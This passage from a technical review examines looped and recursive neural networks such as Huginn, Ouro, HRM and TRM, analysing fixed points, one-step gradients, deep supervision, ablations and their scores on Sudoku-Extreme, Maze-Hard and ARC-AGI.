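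They also decoded the states with the logit lens. Within each of Ouro's later iterations, accuracy was high in the early layers, fell in the middle layers and rose again in the last ones. Ouro has no separate output layers, so its early layers apparently have to turn a near-finished prediction back into a form the later layers can work on. In Huginn, probes for the correct answers to science questions improved over about ten iterations and then levelled off. Both results fit a model that repeatedly processes one working answer better than one that performs a different step in each iteration, although neither test looked for intermediate results.

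Past the trained depth, the stages in the converted Llama stayed the same, while Ouro's drifted from their usual pattern. To test whether stability causes this difference, Blayney and colleagues trained versions of the 140-million-parameter Parcae in which they replaced the matrix A with a single number between 0.25 and 1. Training used at most 16 iterations. At 0.25, the stages and prediction quality held steady up to 128 iterations. At 1, the state kept growing, the stages drifted, and predictions got worse beyond the trained range. Since the models were otherwise the same, this is much stronger evidence for the effect of stability than the comparison between Ouro and the other models.

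The same study helps explain the conflicting reports about whether Huginn settles. By its measure, only 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point, and 0.14% with the long introductory prompt that Geiping and colleagues used when plotting orbits. But it counted a token as settled if the direction of the token's state stayed close to that of the final state for most of the run. Small movements could continue within that margin, and Viakhirev and colleagues may have detected these when they found that no path settled.

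### What a fixed point rules out

Once a deterministic loop reaches a fixed point, further iterations compute nothing new. The update depends only on the encoded problem and the previous state, and neither changes any more, so every layer in the loop repeats the same calculation. An exact orbit would be limited in the same way, because after one full cycle it would only revisit the same states.

Huginn, the converted models and Parcae use randomness only in their starting state, so any search they carry out for a token must happen before the state settles, which it usually does early in a long run. Because the state only comes close to a fixed point, its remaining movement could still carry a trace of a rejected option. In Huginn, however, small disturbances shrink with each iteration, so such a trace would fade unless the model kept renewing it.

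This argument doesn't cover Ouro, whose state keeps changing. But when Zhu and colleagues ran it past four iterations on the question pairs, successive iterations gave the same judgement almost every time. Its benchmark scores also fell over those iterations.

The limit applies to one token at a time. Each token a model writes changes the input and starts a new run of the loop, so a looped model can still try and reject answers in its text. For a single token, a loop that has settled on a wrong answer could reach a different one only if it restarted from a different state and that state led to a different fixed point. Geiping and colleagues' restarts of Huginn showed no sign of this happening.

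## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and where its scores came from

Predicting ordinary text seldom takes trial and error, so a language model may seldom need to search in its latent state. But most Sudoku-solving programs have to backtrack on hard puzzles. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) presented a network, HRM, that solves many of these puzzles, and they believe it does so by searching and backtracking. HRM has 27 million parameters, less than 1% of Huginn's, and learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples. Two months later ARC Prize, the foundation behind one of the benchmarks HRM was tested on, ran its own experiments. It traced most of HRM's score on that benchmark to parts of the method that had attracted little attention.

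### Three sets of puzzles

Wang and colleagues assembled Sudoku-Extreme from several public collections, including puzzles that expert players consider exceptionally hard. They measured difficulty with tdoku, a solver that uses logic to minimize guessing. It made an average of 22 guesses per puzzle, compared with 0.45 on a recent set of handmade puzzles. These counts depend on how tdoku works, though, and a network might solve the same puzzles in another way. The training set has 1,000 puzzles and the test set about 423,000, none of them a rearranged or relabelled version of a training puzzle. An answer counts as correct only if the whole grid is right.

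Maze-Hard has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes, each on a 30 × 30 grid with a shortest route of more than 110 steps. The model must mark the shortest route from start to goal, and any longer route counts as wrong. A breadth-first search, like the one Cheng and Zhang looked for in their recurrent model, can solve these mazes without backtracking.

Each ARC-AGI-1 task has its own hidden rule, such as filling in every enclosed area. The solver sees two or three pairs of small coloured grids, before and after the rule is applied, then has two attempts to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format, but its rules combine more steps. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the average person's score at 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2. The best public systems it lists reached 94.5% and 72.9%, so HRM's much lower scores are interesting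 mainly because the model is so small.

### A fast module and a slow one

HRM consists of two four-layer transformers, a low-level module L and a high-level module H. Each has its own latent state, z_L or z_H, with a vector for every cell of the grid. L updates its state twice, and then H updates once:

z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + e)

z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + e)

z_H ← f_H(z_H + z_L)

The arrow means that the new value replaces the old one, and e is the encoded puzzle, as before. The input injection goes only to L, so H receives e through L. One outer step runs this cycle twice. An output layer then computes the answers for all cells at once from z_H, and both states carry over to the next outer step.

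At test time the model takes 16 outer steps. Each step applies a module six times, for a total of 24 layers. In *Less is More*, the paper that introduced TRM, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) calculated that this gives an effective depth of 384 layers.

Wang and colleagues took the idea of two speeds from the brain, where slower regions guide faster ones. Their computational reason for it is that an ordinary loop does little more once it nears a fixed point. In HRM, L should settle towards a fixed point that depends on the current z_H, so when H changes z_H, the fixed point moves and L has to start settling again. Wang and colleagues call this hierarchical convergence, and their plots show L's updates shrinking within each cycle and jumping after each update of H. But Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that the plots come from a version with seven cycles of seven L updates, while the models that produced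 the scores had two cycles of two, which leaves L very little time to settle.

### Training one outer step at a time

HRM trains on puzzles and their solutions, with no intermediate steps. In a method called deep supervision, the training program compares the model's grid with the correct one after each outer step and adjusts the parameters before the model takes the next outer step from the state it has reached. The gradients, which determine how each parameter should change, never pass from one outer step back to the previous one.

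Like the eight-iteration limit on Huginn's gradients, this cut favours repeatedly correcting one answer over following a longer plan, though it doesn't rule out such a plan. Training rewards each outer step for producing the finished grid from whatever state it receives, and gives it no direct credit for a tentative guess that would help only a later step.

Even within an outer step, the gradients go back only through the last update of H and the last update of L, an approximation called the one-step gradient. Exact gradients would have to pass through all six updates. As in Huginn, the approximation keeps memory use from growing with the length of the loop.

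The justification assumes that the loop has reached a fixed point. The loop on a single number from the first section, s_i = a·s_{i-1} + b·e, shows why this matters. Its fixed point is

s* = b·e / (1 − a)

so raising b by a small amount δ moves the fixed point by δ·e / (1 − a). The one-step gradient treats the previous state as a constant and gives a change of only δ·e. If a is 0.5, this is half the true value but has the right sign, so training would still adjust b in the right direction.

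For a state with many numbers, the Jacobian J takes the place of a, and the factor 1 / (1 − a) becomes

(I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + J³ + …

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. HRM keeps only the I. This is a good approximation if small changes in the state die out quickly, but otherwise the missing terms can alter the direction of the gradient as well as its size. It also assumes a fixed point that HRM probably hasn't reached after four updates, as Jolicoeur-Martineau argues. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that a trained HRM sometimes moves away from a correct answer on very easy puzzles.

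HRM also learns a halting score. After each outer step, a small added component estimates the value of stopping, which depends on whether the current grid is correct, and the value of continuing. When the estimated value of stopping is higher, training usually moves on to a new puzzle. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, this reduced the average during training on Sudoku-Extreme to fewer than two outer steps per puzzle. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) point out in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that the released program ignores the halting score at test time and runs the maximum number of steps. Accuracy did not improve when they used the score to stop early.

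### What the headline scores compare

The table gives the percentage scores that Wang and colleagues reported. The unlooped transformer has eight layers and the same number of parameters as HRM. The other two are language models that write out their reasoning.

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| Unlooped transformer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
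| o3-mini-high | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |

HRM trained on a thousand puzzles of the same kind it was tested on, whereas the language models are general systems without that training. Their scores of zero show that the language models of early 2025 couldn't solve these hard Sudokus, but not that HRM is better at reasoning in general. The unlooped transformer is a fairer baseline because it trained on the same puzzles. But it lacks HRM's two modules, outer steps and halting score, so comparing the two can't show which of these matters.

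The abstract of *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* also describes performance on complex Sudokus as nearly perfect. That result came from training on Sudoku-Extreme-Full, which has 3,831,994 training puzzles, while the 55% result came from training on 1,000. The unlooped transformer reached 16.9% when trained on the larger set, so HRM had a large advantage there too. An independent attempt to reproduce the 1,000-puzzle result, released as *HRM Sudoku-Extreme Checkpoints*, reached 53%.

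The figure of 1,000 training examples counts only the original puzzles, but for Sudoku and ARC, HRM also trained on many variants of them. Wang and colleagues made the Sudoku variants by swapping digits and rearranging rows and columns in ways that keep the rules intact. They made up to 1,000 versions of each ARC task by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring the grids. They did not create variants of the mazes.

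### The evidence for backtracking

Wang and colleagues say that HRM excels at tasks that need extensive search and backtracking. Their evidence is a set of pictures, made by passing the current states through H once more at successive points in a run, decoding the result and drawing the grid.

In the maze, the early pictures show several partial routes. Later ones drop the blocked and roundabout routes and make small corrections to the one that remains. In the Sudoku, some digits break the rules, and later pictures replace some of them. Wang and colleagues compare this to depth-first search, which follows one line of guesses to a dead end and then backtracks. On an ARC task, the grid improves more steadily, which they liken to hill climbing, where repeated small changes improve the current answer. They present all this as a preliminary look and leave it to later work to determine which algorithm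 HRM uses.

The pictures are compatible with search, but also with simpler explanations. The output layer assigns a label to each cell, so a network that is unsure of the route may mark cells on several routes without exploring any of them. The convolutional networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues could solve their mazes by blocking off dead ends, which would also make wrong routes disappear. Refinement also replaces digits in a Sudoku, so changed digits are evidence of backtracking only if contradictions caused the changes. Wang and colleagues didn't alter the states to find out what caused a change.

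### Hidden tasks and the two modules

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) first tested whether HRM's ARC scores held up on tasks that are not available online. HRM solved 32% of 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, in a run that took just over nine hours and cost $148.50. ARC Prize had expected some drop from the 41% claimed for the public tasks because nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. With only 100 tasks, chance could also account for several points. If HRM had been fitted closely to the public tasks, it might have scored 10% or less. On ARC-AGI-2, it solved 2% of 120 hidden tasks. ARC Prize considers the ARC-AGI-1 result impressive for such a small model but doesn't regard the ARC-AGI-2 result as meaningful progress.

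Wang and colleagues supported HRM's two-module design with a measurement called the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a state varies in. If a state varies equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was about 90 for the H module and 30 for the L module, while in an untrained network it was about 41 for both. They found a similar difference between higher and lower regions of the mouse cortex. This suggests that the two modules learn different roles, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that HRM needs the difference to do well.

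ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with one ordinary transformer of about the same size and kept the rest of the method, including the outer steps. The transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning of its settings. With one outer step, the two scored the same. HRM did better with a few more outer steps, but the gap narrowed as the number grew further. HRM does more computation per outer step, which may explain part of its lead. Using more or fewer than two L or H updates lowered the score.

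HRM's hierarchy of two modules contributes little on Sudoku either. Ge and colleagues trained an eight-layer version with only one module, and it did as well as HRM or slightly better after training for 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that a looped transformer with a single state slightly outperformed HRM on Sudoku-Extreme.

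### How HRM learns the rule of an ARC task

When HRM answers an ARC task, it receives only the test grid and a puzzle identifier, a learned vector that stands for one task in one of its rotated or recoloured versions. A person or a language model solves the task by looking at the demonstration pairs, but HRM receives those only during training. It is given the first grid of a pair with the identifier and has to produce the second grid. The identifier and the shared weights must together come to encode the rule.

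The training data therefore has to include the demonstration pairs of the test tasks. The solutions to the test grids are left out, and the hidden tasks went through the same procedure, so this isn't cheating. But HRM can't attempt a new task without further training. Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that they had also tried giving the model the demonstrations as input, which worked well on larger collections of ARC-like tasks, but that identifiers did much better on the small official set.

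Roye-Azar and colleagues tested the identifiers in a released TRM, which uses them in the same way. It solved 40% of 400 tasks with the correct identifiers and none with blank or random ones. They suggest that the identifier works as a key that retrieves a small program for the task, which the shared network then runs. The result fits this idea and almost any other method, because a model without the right identifier has no information about which rule to apply.

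To find out how much HRM learns from other tasks, ARC Prize trained it on only the demonstrations of the 400 evaluation tasks. The original training set also included 400 other ARC tasks and 160 tasks from a related benchmark. Without them, the score fell from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concludes that most of the performance comes from training on the same tasks HRM is tested on, and compares HRM with the method in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025). That method uses a network with 76,000 parameters, which starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles and takes about 20 minutes on each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

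The comparison is apt, but learning from other tasks may matter more than ARC Prize acknowledges. In the reduced experiment, HRM lost ten of its 41 points, about a quarter, even though it could still learn from 399 other evaluation tasks. ARC Prize did not have time to train a separate HRM for each task, but guessed that such a model would score about as well as Liao and Gu's method. If so, about half of HRM's score would depend on training on many tasks together.

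The rotated and recoloured versions add to the training data, and HRM also uses them at test time. It solves each version separately, undoes the rotation or recolouring, and submits the two most common answers. ARC Prize found that 300 versions per task did almost as well as 1,000, and that 30 came within 4% of the best result. Using many versions in training mattered more than using many at test time.

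Voting seems to matter more in the experiments of Roye-Azar and colleagues. Their TRM solved 29.25% of tasks from a single unaltered grid and 40.00% with 1,000 votes. The two findings may be compatible, because ARC Prize measured the effect of a smaller pool of votes, while Roye-Azar and colleagues compared the full pool with no voting, and the first few dozen votes could provide most of the benefit. Voting takes place outside the network, so choosing the most common of 1,000 answers isn't internal search.

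### Sixteen outer steps in training, one at test time

The outer steps had a much larger effect than the two modules. When ARC Prize trained and tested HRM with two outer steps instead of one, its score rose by 13 percentage points. With eight, the score was twice as high as with one. Using the halting score to decide when to stop changed the result by only a few points compared with always taking 16 steps.

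These experiments changed the number of outer steps in training and at test time together, so they don't show whether HRM does better because it has longer to work on each puzzle. ARC Prize separated the two by training one model with up to 16 outer steps and then testing it with 1, 4, 8 and 16. When tested with one outer step, this model scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with only one. Both did the same amount of computation on each test puzzle, so the difference must come from what they learned in training.

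Extra outer steps at test time added less. Jolicoeur-Martineau reads ARC Prize's results as showing that deep supervision raised the score from 19% to 39% overall. If training accounts for more than 15 of those 20 points, the 15 outer steps after the first contribute fewer than five points at test time. When Roye-Azar and colleagues tested the released TRM, it similarly gained only 2.25 points after its first step.

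So on ARC, the number of outer steps mainly affects how HRM learns. Running more outer steps at test time, including any search that extends over several of them, can account for only the last few points of its score. A single outer step could still contain some serial computation or a short search, because it applies 24 layers.

It is less certain why a longer loop in training should produce a better first step. Wang and colleagues say that deep supervision gives the model more frequent feedback and regularises it, discouraging it from fitting its training examples too closely. Ge and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, comparing HRM with consistency models, which are image generators that learn to turn a picture with any amount of added noise directly into a clean one. Such models can produce good images in two to four steps. HRM is similarly trained to go from many intermediate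 states directly to the finished grid, and what it learns from nearly correct states may also help it when it starts from scratch. ARC Prize's experiment doesn't test either explanation.

These scores may also understate how much later steps help a single run. Roye-Azar and colleagues took the vote over 1,000 versions after every step, so the first step's score already includes the benefit of voting. Later steps may mostly correct mistakes that correct votes would have outnumbered anyway.

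The way HRM learns an ARC task also helps explain the small gain at test time. For a person, the hardest part is usually finding the rule. HRM has to do this during training, which adjusts its weights and identifiers until the model reproduces the demonstrations. If anything tries out possible rules, it is the training program. At test time the model only has to apply what it has learned to a new grid.

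### Why Sudoku can be different

In Sudoku the rules are the same for every puzzle, so an identifier gives the model no information about a particular grid. HRM can learn the rules and some solving methods in training, but it has to compute the solution to each test puzzle at inference. Sudoku has no equivalent of training on a test task's demonstrations.

Wang and colleagues themselves found that extra computation at test time brought minimal gains on ARC but helped a great deal on Sudoku. They attribute the minimal gains to ARC solutions needing only a few transformations. On Sudoku, a model trained on the full set with at most eight outer steps solved more puzzles when it ran for 16.

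Ge and colleagues recorded HRM's answer to individual Sudokus after every outer step. In a random sample of ten, it solved four, reaching the correct grids after 2, 4, 5 and 11 steps and then keeping them. Across all their puzzles, HRM did best when it ran the maximum number of steps. Rodrigues and Kang also found that its Sudoku answers kept improving on average over 16 steps, but its maze solutions largely settled after the first update of H. The contrast is therefore not just between ARC and other tasks.

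ARC Prize compared training and test steps only on ARC, so deep supervision may also improve HRM's first attempt at a Sudoku. But deep supervision can't be the whole explanation when a single trained model gets a puzzle wrong ten times in a row and right on the eleventh. The later steps help at test time, and they could be performing search, refinement or serial computation.

On the slowest puzzle, the share of correct cells rose from 60% to 80% over the first four steps, slipped to 75%, and was still only 77% at the ninth step. It then jumped to 88% and then to 100%. A solver that withdrew a wrong guess could produce this dip, but so could one that kept revising a single grid and made some cells worse along the way, so the accuracy figures alone can't distinguish the two.

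## The Tiny Recursive Model

HRM's design involved two networks, an analogy with the brain and an argument about fixed points, and it was unclear which of these were necessary. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps HRM's outer steps and replaces most of the rest with a simpler design. Its main versions have a single two-layer network with five to seven million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM. TRM solved 87.4% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, compared with 55.0% for HRM.

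### One outer step

TRM works with three sets of vectors, each with one vector for every cell of the grid. They are the encoded problem x, the current answer y and a working state z. In one round, the network f updates z six times and then y once:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z)

In a Sudoku puzzle, x holds the given digits. An output layer can turn y into a filled grid, but z can't be read directly in this way. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that HRM's two states already had these roles. In one Sudoku example, decoding the slow state gave the solution, while decoding the fast state did not.

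The same two layers update both z and the answer. The problem x is an input only to the updates of z, which lets the network distinguish the two kinds of update. The given digits can therefore influence the answer only through z.

One outer step consists of three rounds. On a new puzzle, y and z start from fixed initial values. In each round, six calls of the network combine y and z with the clues and change only z, and a seventh call rewrites y. The next round starts from the rewritten y. After the third round, the output layer decodes y into digits. The three rounds take 3 × (6 + 1) = 21 calls of a two-layer network, or 42 layer applications. Both states carry over to the next outer step, so 16 outer steps give an effective depth of 672, compared with 384 for HRM.

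Gradients pass through only the third round. The first two rounds bring y and z closer to a solution, so the third has a better starting point to learn from. Deep supervision works as it does in HRM.

TRM also has a simpler halting score. HRM estimates the value of continuing, which requires an extra run of the whole model at every training step. TRM estimates only whether its current answer is correct, and during training it moves on to a new puzzle when this score is high enough.

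### Training through a whole round

HRM's one-step gradient assumes that the model has reached a fixed point, which it probably hasn't. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that the slow state's updates stay well above zero throughout, even in the longer runs that HRM's designers plotted. In the models that produced HRM's scores, the fast state is updated only once after the slow state changes, and the one-step gradient then assumes that both have converged.

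TRM doesn't need this assumption, because its gradients pass through all seven calls of the last round. When HRM's approximation replaced these gradients, TRM's score on Sudoku-Extreme fell from 87.4% to 56.5%, close to HRM's 55.0%. No other change that Jolicoeur-Martineau reports lowered the score nearly as much, so the gradient probably accounts for much of the difference between the two models. Replacing the loop with a method that does iterate to a fixed point made training slower and the results worse.

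HRM's approximation gives almost no direct credit to an early update that helps only later. Because TRM backpropagates through more steps, training can credit an update of z for improving the answer up to six calls later. This makes it easier to learn a short sequence of dependent steps, or to make a tentative guess and then check it. TRM did not necessarily learn to do either, and a guess that takes several outer steps to test still gets no direct credit.

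### What TRM can do without

Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one part of TRM at a time and trained each version on 1,000 Sudokus and their rearranged copies. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles each version solved.

| Version of TRM | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| Full version | 87.4 |
| HRM's halting scheme | 86.1 |
| Separate networks for z and y | 82.4 |
| No averaging of the weights over training | 79.9 |
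| Four layers, with three updates of z per round | 79.5 |
| Seven states in place of two | 77.6 |
| Attention between cells | 74.7 |
| One state in place of two | 71.9 |
| HRM's one-step gradient | 56.5 |

Several of these changes add parameters and make the model worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this to overfitting, in which a network fits its training puzzles too closely to do well on new ones. A smaller network has less capacity to memorise 1,000 puzzles, and the loop restores the depth it loses.

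The version that does best on Sudoku has no attention. It combines information across cells using fixed learned weights, which suits Sudoku because each cell always shares its row, column and box with the same cells. This version solved none of the mazes, so the model uses attention on the other benchmarks.

The smaller differences in the table are uncertain. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, trained TRM twice on the same data with a slightly different training method. The two runs peaked at 88.4% and 88.1% but ended training at 70.0% and 84.6%. A gap of a few points between two versions could therefore depend on the run or on when training stopped. The 31-point effect of the gradient is much harder to explain this way.

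More recursion inside an outer step helps only up to a point.

| Updates of z per round | Rounds | Layer applications per outer step | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 63.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 81.9 |
| 6 | 3 | 42 | 87.4 |
| 8 | 4 | 72 | 84.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 84 | 85.8 |

TRM's score rises sharply from 6 to 42 layer applications, and the drop after 42 is small enough to be chance. HRM reached only 61.6% with 48 layer applications per outer step, so depth alone doesn't explain TRM's score. Because each row is a separately trained model, the peak shows how much recursion to train with, but not how long a trained model should run.

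### Scores on mazes and ARC

The table compares the published scores of HRM and the two versions of TRM, in per cent.

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

A fault in the training data probably affects the maze results. TRM's program adds rotated and flipped copies of each maze, with the marked route rotated or flipped to match. But a maze can have several equally short routes. Suppose two routes around an open block are equally short, one going right and then down, the other down and then right, and the labeling program always picks the first. Flipping the maze along its diagonal turns the marked route into the second, so the flipped copy teaches the model a route that counts as wrong in the test.

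Glass and colleagues found that TRM scored 84.6% without the copies and 11.7% with the faulty ones. When they worked out the correct route for every copy, its best score rose to 94.5%. The published model also trained with copies but scored 85.3%, close to what Glass and colleagues got without any. It isn't clear why it avoided the drop in accuracy. Much of the remaining error on these mazes came from the training labels and could be removed without improving the loop.

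### The released ARC model

In December 2025, Roye-Azar and colleagues analysed the TRM that ARC Prize had released to verify the ARC-AGI-1 score. Almost 11 of its 40 points came from voting over 1,000 altered versions of each task. TRM is fast enough to make this practical. It processed about 31 grids a second on one high-end graphics processor, so 1,000 versions of a task take about half a minute.

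TRM's count of seven million parameters leaves out its puzzle identifiers, and the model solved nothing without them. Training covers 960 tasks with up to 1,000 versions each, and every version has its own identifier of 512 learned numbers. The identifiers could total about 490 million numbers, some 70 times as many as the network contains. Only a small fraction of them applies to any one grid, but the comparison of TRM's size with that of large language models ignores them all.

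The model reached most of its accuracy after the first recursion step, and nearly all of the small later gain came from the second. Running it for six steps, two more than in training, did not change its accuracy.

Roye-Azar and colleagues call these steps latent cycles, and contrast this model's four with the six in the strongest TRM. Six is the number of z updates per round, so they may have varied the recursion inside an outer step rather than the number of outer steps. *Random Recursive Models* reports a more direct test of outer steps on a related model, which trained with 32 and scored 47.38% on ARC-AGI-1. It still scored 45.79% with only two outer steps at test time. On ARC, then, little of the benefit comes from running either loop for long at test time.

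### Which problems reward a longer run

On Sudoku, by contrast, accuracy rises with more steps. Glass and colleagues trained a simplified TRM with at most 16 outer steps. It solved 85.1% of the test puzzles when run for 8 steps, 91.2% with 16, 94.8% with 32 and 96.7% with 64. The weights were the same each time, so the gain comes entirely from running longer.

Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, made the same kind of comparison across six kinds of problem, using their own 13.6-million-parameter model. Running more outer steps than in training helped most on Sudoku and an arithmetic puzzle, and made little difference on mazes, ARC and the Game of Life.

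The arithmetic puzzle gives the model a calculation and its result but hides the operators. In (3 ? 4) ? 2 = 14, for example, the model has to find the plus and multiplication signs. The longest expressions hide seven operators, which allows 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations. Extra steps should help a model that searches by trial and error, which is an obvious way to solve the puzzle, but they would also help a model that repeatedly corrects one set of operators.

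Most puzzles whose results lie in the range used in training don't seem to need a loop. An unlooped network found the operators in 78.5% of them. When the results were larger than any in training, the unlooped network found the operators in 7.5% of puzzles, TRM in 36.2% and the new model in 71.2%. All the test puzzles used combinations of numbers that were absent from training.

How well the new model handled larger results depended on which updates the gradients passed through. Each outer step has four rounds, and each round updates the working state twice. When the gradients passed through both updates in the last two rounds, the model scored 71.2% on larger results. When they passed through only the final update in each of the last three rounds, it scored 17.9% on larger results, despite scoring 99.6% on familiar ones. The two models do the same computation at test time. A near-perfect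 score on familiar problems is therefore weak evidence that a loop has learned a general method. However, Shakhvalieva and colleagues ran each setting only once.

The Game of Life tests serial computation. Each cell in a grid is live or dead, its next state depends on its eight neighbours, and the model has to give the grid after a stated number of updates. TRM got 7.1% of these grids right, slightly fewer than the unlooped network's 8.2%. TRM did not learn to apply a simple rule repeatedly, even with hundreds of layer applications available.

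The new model scored 66.1%, so looping itself is not the obstacle. Part of the difference may come from the batch size, the number of examples a model trains on at once, which was 768 for TRM and 8,192 for the new model. When Shakhvalieva and colleagues processed the same 8,192 examples in four parts and added up the gradients, which should make little difference, accuracy on unfamiliar cases fell from 63.2% to 37.7%. These loops seem delicate to train, and a failure like TRM's may be due more to the training than to limits on what the design can compute.

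Their model also limits how far each update can move the working state. If an update is large relative to the state, the model scales it down, and a learned gate then sets how much of it to apply. All such measures together cut the variation between runs on the Game of Life from about three percentage points to a tenth of a point.

Shakhvalieva and colleagues report 98.4% on Sudoku-Extreme, but this is not directly comparable with TRM's 87.4% because they trained on the full set of puzzles, whereas TRM had 1,000 and their rearranged copies. They say they retrained TRM, but the Sudoku and ARC-AGI-1 scores they list for it match the published ones exactly.

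Solving mazes takes some depth, but apparently not much. In *Random Recursive Models*, a maze model with no outer steps solved 82.9% of mazes with 16 layer applications and 87.1% with 24, and adding more made little difference. The shortest route through each maze has more than 110 steps, so this model can't be tracing it one cell per layer application. It must cover several cells at a time or work on many parts of the maze at once, for example by closing off dead ends. TRM already uses hundreds of layer applications on a maze, which would explain why models of its kind gain little from running longer.

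### One state, and layers in random order

The ablations suggested that TRM needs both y and z. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that without z the model would lose the record of how it reached its answer, and without y it would have to store the answer in z, which would leave less room for reasoning.

Glass and colleagues think the separate answer state mainly prevents memorisation. A plain single-state version they trained solved 99.3% of the training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles, so it could store answers but had overfitted. In TRM, the output layer reads only the answer state, y, which changes once per round, and this may make memorisation harder.

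Their simplified TRM, called STRM, has one state s and one update rule:

s ← (1 − a) · s + a · f(s + x)

They also rescale s before it enters the network. The rate a differs between the 512 numbers in each cell's vector. Where a is 1, the new output replaces the old value, while at the slowest rate, 1/49, the value moves only 1/49 of the way towards the new output per call, so it averages over dozens of calls. The output layer reads only the slower half of the numbers.

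With this change, STRM beat TRM on Sudoku by 92.1% to 88.3% at the best point in training, and it didn't collapse later. Giving every number the same rate lowered its final score from 91.2% to 81.9%, and letting the output layer also read the fast numbers lowered it to 86.9%. These results favour the memorisation explanation but don't exclude the other one, because the slow half of the state could still serve as a stored answer and the fast half as working memory.

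*Random Recursive Models* removes even the fixed order of the layers. Its Sudoku and ARC models have two layers, and the program picks one at random at each step, in both training and testing. The Sudoku model has a single state and the same total of 672 layer applications as TRM, and it solved 87.2% of the puzzles. When the researchers randomised only the order of TRM's two layers, it solved 89.2%, slightly more than the ordinary version.

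So a good Sudoku solver of this kind doesn't need its layers to alternate in a fixed order, with one preparing something for the other. Each layer has to make progress from whatever state it receives, even if the same layer has just run. This fits iterative refinement well, but it is weaker evidence against an ordered procedure, because the state itself can determine what a layer does next, as Wu and colleagues showed for models that follow links. The solver could also be testing alternatives, as long as the state records which ones it has tried. The result doesn't show how an ordinary TRM works, because these models were trained with a random layer order from the start.

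### Small recursive models on ARC in late 2026

Jolicoeur-Martineau compared TRM with language models from 2025. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.0% and 4.9%) but behind Grok 4 (66.7% and 16.0%). *Less is More* won the first-place paper award in that year's ARC Prize contest. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-2, which combined a language model with components based on TRM, scored 24.0%.

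The comparison soon went out of date. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified scores on ARC-AGI-2 of 37.6% for the language model Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system built on Gemini 3 Pro. A year later, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen had won the contest with 91.25% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and that three other teams had passed 85%. The contest limits how much computation an entry can use, so this progress isn't confined to very large commercial systems.

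Small recursive models have improved much less. The table compares their percentage scores on the public tasks with those of two systems that have no recursive network. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small ordinary transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Case and Danger's program AlexNot, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It explicitly searches through possible rules for each task, keeping several candidates at once and favouring the rules that describe the grids most compactly.

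| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| TRM | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Random layer order (*Random Recursive Models*) | 47.4 | not reported |
| STRM (Glass and colleagues) | 50.0 | 8.3 |
| 13.6-million-parameter model (Shakhvalieva and colleagues) | 59.5 | 11.7 |
| Ordinary transformer (Vakde) | 44 | 7 |
| AlexNot (Case and Danger) | not reported | 13.3 |

The public ARC-AGI-2 set has 120 tasks, so STRM's lead over TRM on it is less than one task. The highest score Glass and colleagues cite for a small recursive model is 16.0%, from one with more layers and longer training. Contest entries face hidden tasks, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with these, but the gap to 91.25% is far too large for that to matter. A network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, though Faisal does not report whether it is recursive.

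Small models do better on the puzzles they are trained on. In Shakhvalieva and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model about 2,000 times the size of theirs, solved none of the Sudokus or mazes. Qwen had not been trained on these puzzles, and the researchers didn't test the leading commercial models.

Vakde's result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that recursion explains TRM's ARC scores. His transformer has no loop, but like TRM it trains on the demonstrations of the test tasks and learns a separate vector for each task. The two systems score about the same, which suggests that this way of learning the rules matters more on ARC than recursion does.

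## What happens inside the two puzzle solvers as they iterate

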